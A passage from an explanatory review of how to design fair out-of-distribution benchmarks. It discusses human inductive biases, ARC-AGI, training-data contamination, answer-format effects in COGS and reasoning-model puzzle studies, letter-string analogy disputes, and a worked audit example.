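Their mistakes suggest what they assumed. In 24.4% of all errors, people translated each word into exactly one circle, as if there were no functions. In 23.3% of the errors on "kiki" instructions, they joined the two sides without reversing them. Lake and colleagues call these tendencies the one-to-one bias and iconic concatenation. They add a third, mutual exclusivity, the expectation that different words have different meanings.

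To study these biases directly, the researchers gave 22 people questions that the examples did not settle. One question showed that "dax" meant red and asked what "zup" meant. With only red and blue circles available, 18 of the 22 answered with a single blue circle. Fewer people avoided red when they had six colours to choose from or when other examples suggested that two words could share a meaning, so the bias is not a rigid rule.

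In the last experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif", without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words, although nothing in the experiment supported these answers over many others. Agreement among people is therefore weak evidence that the examples determine an answer.

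The "kiki" instructions are more informative, because people's own biases lead to the wrong answer. People answered 86.4% of the single-function items with "kiki" correctly, and only the examples could have taught them to reverse the order. A designer can make the same comparison for any test by asking the questions to a second group of people who haven't seen the examples. If the second group gives the expected answers nearly as often, the first group's success is weak evidence that they learned from the examples.

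### A network trained to share human assumptions

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a small transformer practice at this kind of task instead of building the assumptions into its architecture. The network trained on 100,000 miniature languages, each with randomly generated rules. For each language, it received examples and had to translate new instructions. The researchers kept the language from the human experiment out of the training set.

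In the best training run, the network translated every instruction from the human test correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled its answers instead, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, although one-to-one translations made up 56.3% of its errors and only 24.4% of theirs.

The similar mistakes don't reveal where people's biases come from. During training, Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers with one-to-one translations and misapplied rules, at about the rates they had observed in people. The experiment does establish that a standard network can acquire such biases from data. (The networks that could not repeat a word nine times had the same kind of training.)

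Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN. They kept its vocabulary but repeatedly changed which word had which meaning, so the network had to infer the meaning of "jump" from the current examples. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" test wrong, while the network trained with changing meanings got 0.22% wrong. The changes train a network to treat words of the same type as interchangeable, much as Patel and colleagues' additional verbs did.

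The method changed only the assumptions it trained. The error rate was 100% on the SCAN test with longer outputs and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. Swapping word meanings gives no information about length or new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the training helps when the new task as a whole resembles the practice tasks, even if the individual questions don't resemble the examples given with them.

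### A fixed list of permitted knowledge

François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that designers state in advance what knowledge a test may assume. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can give a system any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. By his definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to learn new skills that are hard to generalise to.

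For his list of permitted knowledge, Chollet turned to the "core knowledge" that developmental psychologists attribute to infants or very young children:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other by contact.
- Some things act in pursuit of goals.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared and added.
- Shapes have elementary properties, such as symmetry, and can be inside or next to one another.

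The list excludes language and cultural symbols. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new input.

A public list gives people and machines the same official starting point. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because two rules that use only objects, numbers and shapes can fit the same grids. In the puzzle with the grey template, for example, "delete the most frequent colour" requires only counting. To exclude such a rule, a designer would also need more examples or a measure of simplicity, as in the C-test.

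The list also omits some of what test-takers have already learned. The human participants are adults, and many have met similar puzzles in intelligence tests or video games. Pretrained models have learned a great deal that isn't on the list, including, in many cases, earlier ARC puzzles.

### How human trials select the puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, uses trials to show that people can solve the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, it tested more than 400 members of the public and required that at least two people solve each task within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that the games require only core knowledge, that their difficulty was set through trials with people, and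 that people can solve all of them.

The claim that people can solve every task in a test describes the group as a whole, not a typical person. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on ARC-AGI-1. For 790 of the 800 public tasks, at least one person found the answer within three attempts, but the average score on the harder half was 64.2%.

A rule that requires two successes also lets ambiguous tasks through. Suppose a task has five equally plausible answers, ten people try it, and each may submit two different answers. Each person then has a 40% chance of hitting the one marked correct. The probability that at least two of the ten succeed is

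1 − 0.6¹⁰ − 10 · 0.4 · 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.95.

A task on which everyone guesses among five answers would pass 95% of the time. The wrong answers would reveal the guessing, because people would keep giving the same four. The second attempt does help when only two rules fit, since a test-taker who notices both can submit both answers.

The table compares people with the best AI results on each version. The model scores for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. The first two rows are rough comparisons because people and models worked on different sets of tasks.

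| Version | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% on average; 790 of 800 tasks had at least one solver | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% on average; every task had at least two solvers | 91.25% (Fields Model, the winner of the 2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Every game had human solvers | 81.2% in the standard set-up (Claude Fable 5.2); 100% when the system carries its reasoning over from move to move (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

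Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was fast. The winning score in the previous year's competition was 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025). On ARC-AGI-3, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human participant on 96% of levels.

These scores show that the tasks aren't beyond current AI systems, but they don't show that the systems solved them from core knowledge and a few demonstrations, as Chollet's question requires. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that reached 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard without internet access. They write, test and revise programs that transform the grids. The agents run on a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, which retains what it learned in pretraining even when it is offline.

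A weaker result may better show what a system can achieve with the permitted knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Because such a model has not been pretrained on web data, its developers could in principle list everything it had seen.

### Words and pictures already met in pretraining

The same uncertainty affects tests built by withholding material from a training set. If a model's pretraining data included the withheld material, the test may not be out of distribution for that model.

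Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) studied this problem in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*. They used COGS, which restricts some words to one role in training and tests them in another. For instance, "hedgehog" appears in training as the subject of a sentence ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). A network trained from scratch on COGS has never seen "hedgehog" as an object before the test, whereas T5, which was pretrained on a large collection of web text, has presumably seen it in that role many times.

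Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words with either new strings of letters or new symbols for which T5 had no learned representation. T5's accuracy fell in both cases, and fell further with the new symbols. The drop was larger when the model had been pretrained on more data. They conclude that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise to new combinations.

However, the new symbols may exaggerate the problem, because a randomly chosen representation can be unlike that of any word the model has learned to process. A failure might then come from the strange input rather than from an inability to use a noun in a new role. A new string of letters is closer to what a person sees when reading an unknown word, although it may resemble familiar words and so provide clues.

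Earlier exposure does not make a test unfair in the sense used here. Sentences about hedgehogs give the model more information about the right answers, which makes it easier to argue that its experience was sufficient. But the designer no longer has a reason to call the test out-of-distribution, and a high score may then reflect memory of the word in its new role.

In image recognition, researchers have dealt with exposure by filtering the training data. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from the web, recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than older models trained only on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. But CLIP may have seen similar images in training, because the web also contains sketches and paintings.

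Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?*, removed web images that were very similar to the test images from CLIP's training data, until the rest were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. They then trained CLIP again. Its accuracy dropped on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images could not explain most of its success.

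*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, filtered training data by style instead. One training set contained only natural photographs and another only renditions such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on one style did much worse on the other, and the researchers found that training examples in the same style as the test explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. They describe its apparent out-of-distribution generalisation as an illusion created by web-scale data.

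The two results are compatible. A training set with no close copy of a particular sketch of a dog can still contain thousands of other sketches, from which a model can learn how drawings relate to objects. Searching for near-duplicates therefore tests whether the model could have memorised the test items, but not whether the test's domain is new to it.

New combinations can be checked in the same way. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) selected pictures with pairs of objects that never occurred together in the pretraining data. The frequency of each individual object in that data was a good predictor of CLIP's performance on the pairs. So CLIP can handle some combinations that are new to it, but it may fail on a pair of rare objects because it has seen too few examples of each object.

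### What outsiders can check

All these studies required access to the training data or the ability to retrain a model. Most developers of leading models provide neither. Some checks are still possible, but they are better at revealing exposure than at ruling it out.

Dates are the simplest evidence of whether a model has seen a test. The developers of Chinchilla collected its training data in 2020, before the sentences in Lampinen's test were published, so the model can't have copied them from that data. The data may still have included similar material, and the collection date doesn't show what developers added in later training stages.

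Some designers put a canary string, a unique and meaningless sequence of characters, into every file of a benchmark. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on those files. Chinchilla's training data showed no sign of the string for Lampinen's test. But people can post the questions online without the string, so its absence is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen them.

Lampinen, who works at Google DeepMind, could also search the web text Chinchilla had trained on, and found none of the test sentences there. A broader search for the pattern "The … that the … behind the …", allowing any nouns and verbs and a few other prepositions, found 181 sentences. Lampinen read 50 of them. All began with a singular noun, most often in the phrase "The fact that", and only 43 had the nested structure. At least seven of these contained clear grammatical errors.

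Searching a model's training data reveals more about its prior exposure than anyone can establish about human participants, since nobody can search everything a person has heard. But this search covered only one pattern of words, and Lampinen acknowledges that the training data may contain equivalent structures in other forms. Outsiders can run similar searches on public collections of web text, but they have to assume that the undisclosed training data is similar.

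A model's output can also reveal that it has seen similar tasks before. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, while people see the same grids in colour. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The mapping from digits to colours is arbitrary, so the model must have learned it before the test. ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles private, which prevents models from memorising the answers, but models can still be trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

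When designers can't rule out earlier exposure, they can change the parts of the test that it might help with. Lake and colleagues randomly assigned nonsense words to colours and functions for each participant, so nobody could have learned the assignments beforehand. The same randomisation works for language models. It removes the advantage of knowing particular words, but general skills, such as looking for a rule in a few examples, can still help.

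Not knowing what a model was trained on usually weakens the conclusions we can draw from its successes more than those we can draw from its failures. If the examples in the prompt and the stated assumptions already determine the answer, the model has enough information regardless of its other training data. Those data can still mislead it, as when a model imitates internet text instead of following the rules of grammar. A designer must therefore make sure the model has been told what kind of answer to give before counting a failure against it.

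## Failures caused by the answer format or the test conditions

Even with clear instructions, a system that has all the information it needs may fail because the test also requires a very long answer, accurate counting or an arbitrary way of numbering variables. Such a test is fair by the definition used so far if its answers are fully determined, but it is still unfair in a wider sense if passing requires something other than the skill it is meant to measure.

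### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes this problem using a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in the 1960s. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone prompts it to use that knowledge. For example, people who get lost in deeply nested sentences still know the grammar.

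Psychologists who study infants and animals try to remove such obstacles before drawing conclusions. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When they only had to watch puppet shows, babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did know. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

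Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes that still fooled them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
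- Give people the machine's limits. One network labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it could choose only from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with networks more often than chance would predict.
- Give each the materials that suit it. People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then fail abruptly. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had selected the pieces for people. With pieces selected for networks, the networks failed abruptly too.

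Psychologists call the extra requirements of a test "auxiliary task demands". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that these demands can hide a model's abilities.

### Near-zero scores on COGS

COGS, the benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas, contains three tests of new sentence structures that seemed almost impossible for neural networks:

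- In training, phrases such as "on the table" describe only objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". In the test they describe subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".
- Training sentences contain at most two nested clauses. Test sentences contain between three and twelve, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted".
- The same limits apply to chains of phrases such as "the ball in the bottle in the box on the floor".

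*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists results for nine models, all of which scored 0% on modified subjects. Eight of them scored at most 5% on nested clauses and at most 12% on nested phrases. The ninth scored 25% and 35%, but its developers had tuned it with examples from the test distribution. The nine models scored between 53% and 99% on the remaining tests, which use familiar structures and put words in new roles.

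Training choices explain some low scores on COGS. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues raised the overall score from 35% to 81% by changing how the network encodes positions and how long it trains. Their model reached 95% on the non-structural tests but still scored 0% on all three structural tests.

Wu and colleagues looked to the formulas for the cause of the remaining failures. The table shows the formulas for "A zebra needed to walk" in COGS and in their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, split into rows. Each formula column reads from top to bottom as one complete formula, with AND or a semicolon between the rows.

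| Part of the meaning | COGS | ReCOGS |
|---|---|---|
| There is a zebra | `zebra(x_1)` | `zebra(47)` |
| The zebra needs something | `need.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `need(13) AND agent(13, 47)` |
| What it needs is an act of walking | `need.xcomp(x_2, x_4)` | `xcomp(13, 48) AND walk(48)` |
| The same zebra does the walking | `walk.agent(x_4, x_1)` | `agent(48, 47)` |

The "agent" is whoever performs the action, and "xcomp" links the needing to the walking. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word, counting from 0, so the zebra is x_1 and the walking is x_4. In logic, these names are arbitrary as long as each thing keeps its own name throughout, but COGS accepts an answer only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol.

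The researchers trained small LSTMs and transformers from scratch, 20 times for each version of the data. They first deleted redundant symbols. COGS writes x_1 as three symbols (x, an underscore and a number), of which only the number matters. Deleting the x and the underscore raised the transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on a test in which a name seen only by itself in training becomes the object of a sentence. The original format probably biases a network towards writing x after a comma even where a name belongs, because x follows a comma 44,846 times in the training formulas, whereas Emma, the most common name, follows one only 4,279 times. Deleting the brackets and commas as well lowered accuracy to 73.4%, so shortening the format doesn't always make the task easier. None of these deletions significantly improved accuracy on the structural tests.

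The tests with deeper nesting also have longer sentences, and therefore higher variable numbers. If the highest number in training is 47, the network has the same problem with 48 as with an untrained position code. Wu and colleagues added up to 3,072 training examples, made by joining existing ones end to end and renumbering the variables. The joined examples were longer but no more deeply nested. Both kinds of network then handled deep nesting far better than the best published models, so most of this failure came from length rather than depth.

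### Modified subjects and missing evidence

Wu and colleagues doubt that the test on modified subjects is fair even by Geiger and colleagues' criterion. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has seen phrases like "on the table" only after objects could reasonably infer that they can't follow a subject. The numbering supports this inference, because these phrases come late in every training sentence and so have only high numbers.

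The researchers tried several changes to the training data that give modifying phrases a wider range of numbers.

| Change to some of the training sentences | LSTM on modified subjects | Transformer on modified subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Object moved to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Object moved to the front, and "um" inserted | 8.7% | 20.5% |
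| Phrases with participles added ("A leaf painting the spaceship froze") | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Phrases with participles added, written with the same symbol as "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues blame the numbering for most of the original failure, but the table only partly supports this. Moving the object and inserting "um" change the numbers without adding any modified subjects, and these changes raised the scores to at most 20.5%. The large improvements came from adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in which a phrase modifies the subject. The original training set had no modified subjects, so these improvements could come from the new numbering, the new examples of modified subjects, or both.

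ReCOGS combines several of the changes. It omits the redundant symbols, adds joined examples, moves some objects to the front and inserts some "um"s, but doesn't include the phrases with participles. It also replaces the word positions with random numbers and accepts any answer that becomes the expected formula when its variables are renamed consistently. For example, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)` because both describe one sturdy table, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` doesn't because it describes a table and some other sturdy thing.

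The revised benchmark is still hard. Both networks scored nearly 100% on ordinary test sentences, but on modified subjects the LSTM scored 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Replacing the word positions with random numbers, while changing nothing else, also made the benchmark harder. The original numbering had therefore made COGS too hard in some respects, but too easy in others because networks could rely on the match between the numbers and the word order.

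### A format that leaves out part of the meaning

A change of format can also flatter a model. Qiu and colleagues proposed a version of COGS without variables in 2022, and models scored much better on it. In this version, the sentence about the zebra becomes

`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`.

Wu and colleagues point out that the simplified formula means "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", because nothing in it shows that the two zebras are the same animal. If one zebra needs another to walk, but no zebra needs itself to walk, the formula is true and "A zebra needed to walk" is false. The format can't express "A zebra saw itself" either.

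The scores on this version are therefore higher partly because the task is easier. A model can get full marks without keeping track of which mentions refer to the same animal, which is one of the hardest parts of interpreting a sentence. The zebra example also suggests a test for any new format. If the old version of an answer could be true while the new one is false, or the reverse, the new format has changed the task.

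### The Illusion of Thinking

Answer length became the subject of a 2025 dispute about reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested such models on four puzzles that can grow in size while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved crossing a river, jumping checkers and rearranging stacked blocks. The prompts contained all the rules, so the models had enough information, and a simulator checked every move.

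Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Even giving them an explicit algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models lack generalisable problem-solving abilities for planning tasks and are limited in exact computation.

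In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) attributes the failures to the experimental design. The clearest objection concerns the river crossing puzzle, in which each actor has an agent and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used such cases and scored every answer as a failure, including any correct statement that the puzzle was impossible. A simple search would have revealed the mistake, because six pairs and a boat can be distributed over two river banks in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways. The objection is decisive for these cases, but it can't explain failures with five pairs or fewer.

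Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token answer has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but not for the 8,191 needed for 13. No model could therefore have passed the largest tests. However, Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, even though the solution for eight disks takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

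Lawsen suggests that the models misjudged how long their answers could be and cut them short. In an informal rerun on Twitter, one model stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This remark doesn't show how often models stopped for that reason. Shojaee and colleagues also kept only answers in the requested format, which may have removed some that were openly incomplete. The shorter chains of thought could mean either that the models gave up or that they were trying to limit their output, so both sides can cite them.

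Rare errors in single tokens could also make accuracy collapse. If each token is correct with probability p, and the model never corrects an error, an answer of T tokens is entirely correct with probability pᵀ. The Tower of Hanoi with nine disks requires 511 moves, or about 5,110 tokens. With p = 0.9999, the model succeeds about 60% of the time, but with p = 0.999, only about 0.6% of the time. A model could therefore have learned the procedure and still almost never complete it. Lawsen mentions this formula but objects to using it as proof of a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models can't adapt to their own limitations.

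Whether such slips count against the model depends on the skill being tested. They are strong evidence that the model can't carry out long procedures exactly, but weak evidence that it doesn't understand the puzzle.

To separate the two, Lawsen asked models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore state a correct procedure. But the program is the same for 3 disks as for 15, and models may have memorised it because it is a standard exercise in programming courses. The computer then makes the moves, so the new format removes the work on which the models had failed, much as the formulas without variables removed the need to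 keep track of the zebra.

Lawsen also found that the block puzzle prompt specifies the shortest solution, yet the simulator accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent its effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model used in both the original experiment and Lawsen's test. All the models in both date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed don't show what current systems can do.

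### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The other dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

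Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss these letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have learned them in training. They put the alphabet in a new order that begins x y l k w b f z t n, included it in the prompt, and made the relevant steps two letters long instead of one. The performance of 121 students stayed at a similar level, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did well only when it had to delete a repeated letter or sort the string, and neither task requires a letter that isn't already in the string.

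Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 28 partly reordered alphabets and several alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people answered 75.4% correctly, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with less familiar ones. People and models both did poorly on the hardest problems, where people answered 26.0% correctly and GPT-4 19.5%. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could follow the order of the new alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the preceding letter at least 97% of the time.

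In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that the solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting the items in a list. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters in 10.8% of cases. It solved 21.7% of the analogies without code, but did about as well as people when it could write and run code. When the researchers told the code-enabled version not to use code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so the code must have caused the improvement.

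Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of this reply gives an example. The string q a h v changes to q a h m, and the question is how k w b f should change. GPT-4, which had not been told that positions mattered, wrote code to look up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet and found that the last letter had moved from 15 to 17. It then moved the last letter of k w b f two places and correctly answered k w b t. The preprint also reports nearly identical results with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just created, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

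Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter comes after b, not that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet. They add that arithmetic goes against the purpose of these puzzles, whose inventors wanted to study general ways of seeing similarities. Code turns unfamiliar strings into familiar sequences such as 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, which removes the unfamiliarity that the critics wanted to test. Webb and colleagues accept this description but see the conversion as a strength, because people also solve new problems by translating them into familiar ones, and GPT-4 found the translation by itself.

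GPT-4's perfect score on the next-letter task shows that it could apply a step of one without counting. But to solve an analogy, it also had to recognise the step in the example, and its score of 10.8% on the distance task suggests that it often couldn't. This supports Webb and colleagues' claim that a specific weakness held the model back. It is less clear whether that weakness lies outside analogical reasoning, since recognising how two letters are related is part of what an analogy test measures.

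Some of the questions also have more than one defensible answer. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w, in an alphabet that begins x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. On one type of problem, where the solver has to repair a sequence with steps of two, GPT-4 with code got none of ten questions right by the official key. All ten answers followed a valid alternative rule, so the score reflects a disagreement about which rule is more natural rather than an inability to find one.

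The original criticism largely no longer applies to newer models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems to five recent models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
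| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study scored 51.5% with steps of two, and only GLM-5.3 did worse. The results refute any general claim that language models can't solve these problems. They don't show how the models overcame the earlier difficulty, because Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code. The shuffled alphabet had also been public since 2023, and all the questions used that one alphabet. The lowest scores should also be interpreted cautiously. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% on repairing sequences with steps of two, but all of GPT-4's wrong answers on that type of problem had followed a valid rule.

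### Failures that survive a change of format

A failure is better evidence of a missing skill if it persists in a new format that demands the same work. Renaming variables meets this condition, but replacing a list of moves with a program does not. The change must also add no evidence about the generalisation being tested. The phrases with participles in COGS did add such evidence.

For the Tower of Hanoi, a designer could request the solution in stages of 50 moves, with each answer continuing from the last. Each answer would be short, but the model would still have to work out every move. If accuracy still collapsed at the same number of disks, the length of a single answer could not be the reason.

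Successes need the same check. In another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, solvers had to fill in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When the gap was always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people 71.5%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 stated the position of the gap correctly in nine out of nine cases, so it had not simply misread the new format. Replacing the digits with other symbols only lowered its score from 81.0% to 79.2%.

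How to interpret such mixed results depends on the claim being tested. Success in one suitable format can show that a system has an ability at all, as the puppet shows did for the babies. Webb and colleagues argue this way. Lewis and Mitchell ask whether the ability is robust, and a large drop in an equivalent format is evidence against that.

Firestone cites image networks' difficulty in judging whether two shapes are the same as an example of a failure that survives scrutiny. In a study by Kim and colleagues, nine networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but they stayed at or near chance on whether the shapes were identical. A restricted list of labels can't explain this, because people and networks had the same two labels, and the researchers also ruled out sharper human eyesight. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better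 than chance after a million.

Kim and colleagues blamed feedforward networks (those in which signals travel only from input to output) in general. Firestone limits the conclusion to the networks that Kim and colleagues tested. This caution seems justified, because Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. Even a failure that persists through every change of format may therefore be specific to the systems tested.

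## How to design and audit a fair benchmark

A designer can check a benchmark for fairness in seven steps, most of them before testing any model:

1. State what experience the system gets and which assumptions it may make.
2. Show that a reference learner with this experience and these assumptions can answer every question.
3. Search for rival rules that fit the training data but give different answers.
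4. Check which combinations the training data cover, and how often.
5. Vary the answer format without changing the work.
6. Fix which data developers may use to tune their systems.
7. Report results separately for questions with different degrees of support.

An auditor can apply the same steps to an existing benchmark, but often has to work out from the data what its designer assumed.

### A language for signal lamps

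Suppose a designer invents a small language for controlling a lamp. Each of its ten colour words produces one flash of that colour. It also has two modifiers, "twice", which repeats the signal so far, and "stop", which adds a white flash at the end. Up to two modifiers can follow the colour word, and they apply from left to right, so "red stop twice" means red, white, red, white (RWRW). There are 10 commands without a modifier, 20 with one and 40 with two.

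In the first draft of the test, a network is trained on the 30 commands with at most one modifier and tested on translating the 40 with two. The designer states one assumption, that colour words are interchangeable, so replacing "red" with "green" in a command turns the red flashes green and changes nothing else. The draft looks reasonable because the training commands include every modifier with every colour.

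A reference learner for this assumption can replace the colour word with a blank and look up the remaining pattern. The training data contain three patterns: the blank alone, the blank with "twice" and the blank with "stop". The test uses four other patterns, so the learner can't answer any of the questions. A learner that assumes more might do better, but the rival rules show how much it would have to assume.

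| Command | Intended signal | Rival signal | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| red twice twice | RRRR | RRR | "twice" repeats only the last flash |
| red twice stop | RRW | RWRW | "stop" adds a white flash after every coloured one |
| red stop twice | RWRW | RWW | "twice" repeats only the last flash |
| red stop stop | RWW | RW | "stop" does nothing if the signal already ends in white |

Each rival rule fits all 30 training commands and is about as simple as the intended one. The designer could exclude the rivals by assuming that "twice" always repeats everything before it, but that is the rule the network was supposed to learn.

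To repair the draft, the designer moves one command of each pattern into the training set, each with a different colour. One of them is "amber stop twice", which means AWAW. Every rival in the table now contradicts a training example. The reference learner has now learned all seven patterns and translates the remaining 36 commands correctly. Its success is stronger evidence that the test is fair than the failure of four rivals, because the designer may have overlooked a fifth. Any rule that fits the training data and treats all colours alike must turn "red stop twice" into RWRW.

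The repair also changes what the test measures. The first draft tested whether the network could combine modifiers it had only seen apart, while the new version tests whether it can carry a pattern over from one colour to another. To keep the original question, a designer would need more modifiers, so that training can show how some pairs combine while the test uses other pairs.

A computer can help search for rival rules. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, study methods that look for several rules that fit the same training data but rely on different features. Such a method might find a rival that no designer would think of, but a rival could still exist even if the method finds none.

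If the system being tested is a pretrained language model, the English words "twice" and "stop" give away part of the answer, so the designer should replace them with random nonsense words. The signals could be written as letters, numbers or full colour names, as long as the order of the flashes stays visible. Answers that only count the flashes of each colour would not work, because RWRW and RRWW both contain two red and two white flashes.

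### Tests inside the training coverage

Nobody can list every pattern in crystals and count how often each occurs in training, as the lamp designer can, so materials scientists often build OOD tests by a rule of thumb, such as removing all materials that contain a certain element. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They focused on predicting formation energy, the change in energy when a material forms from its elements.

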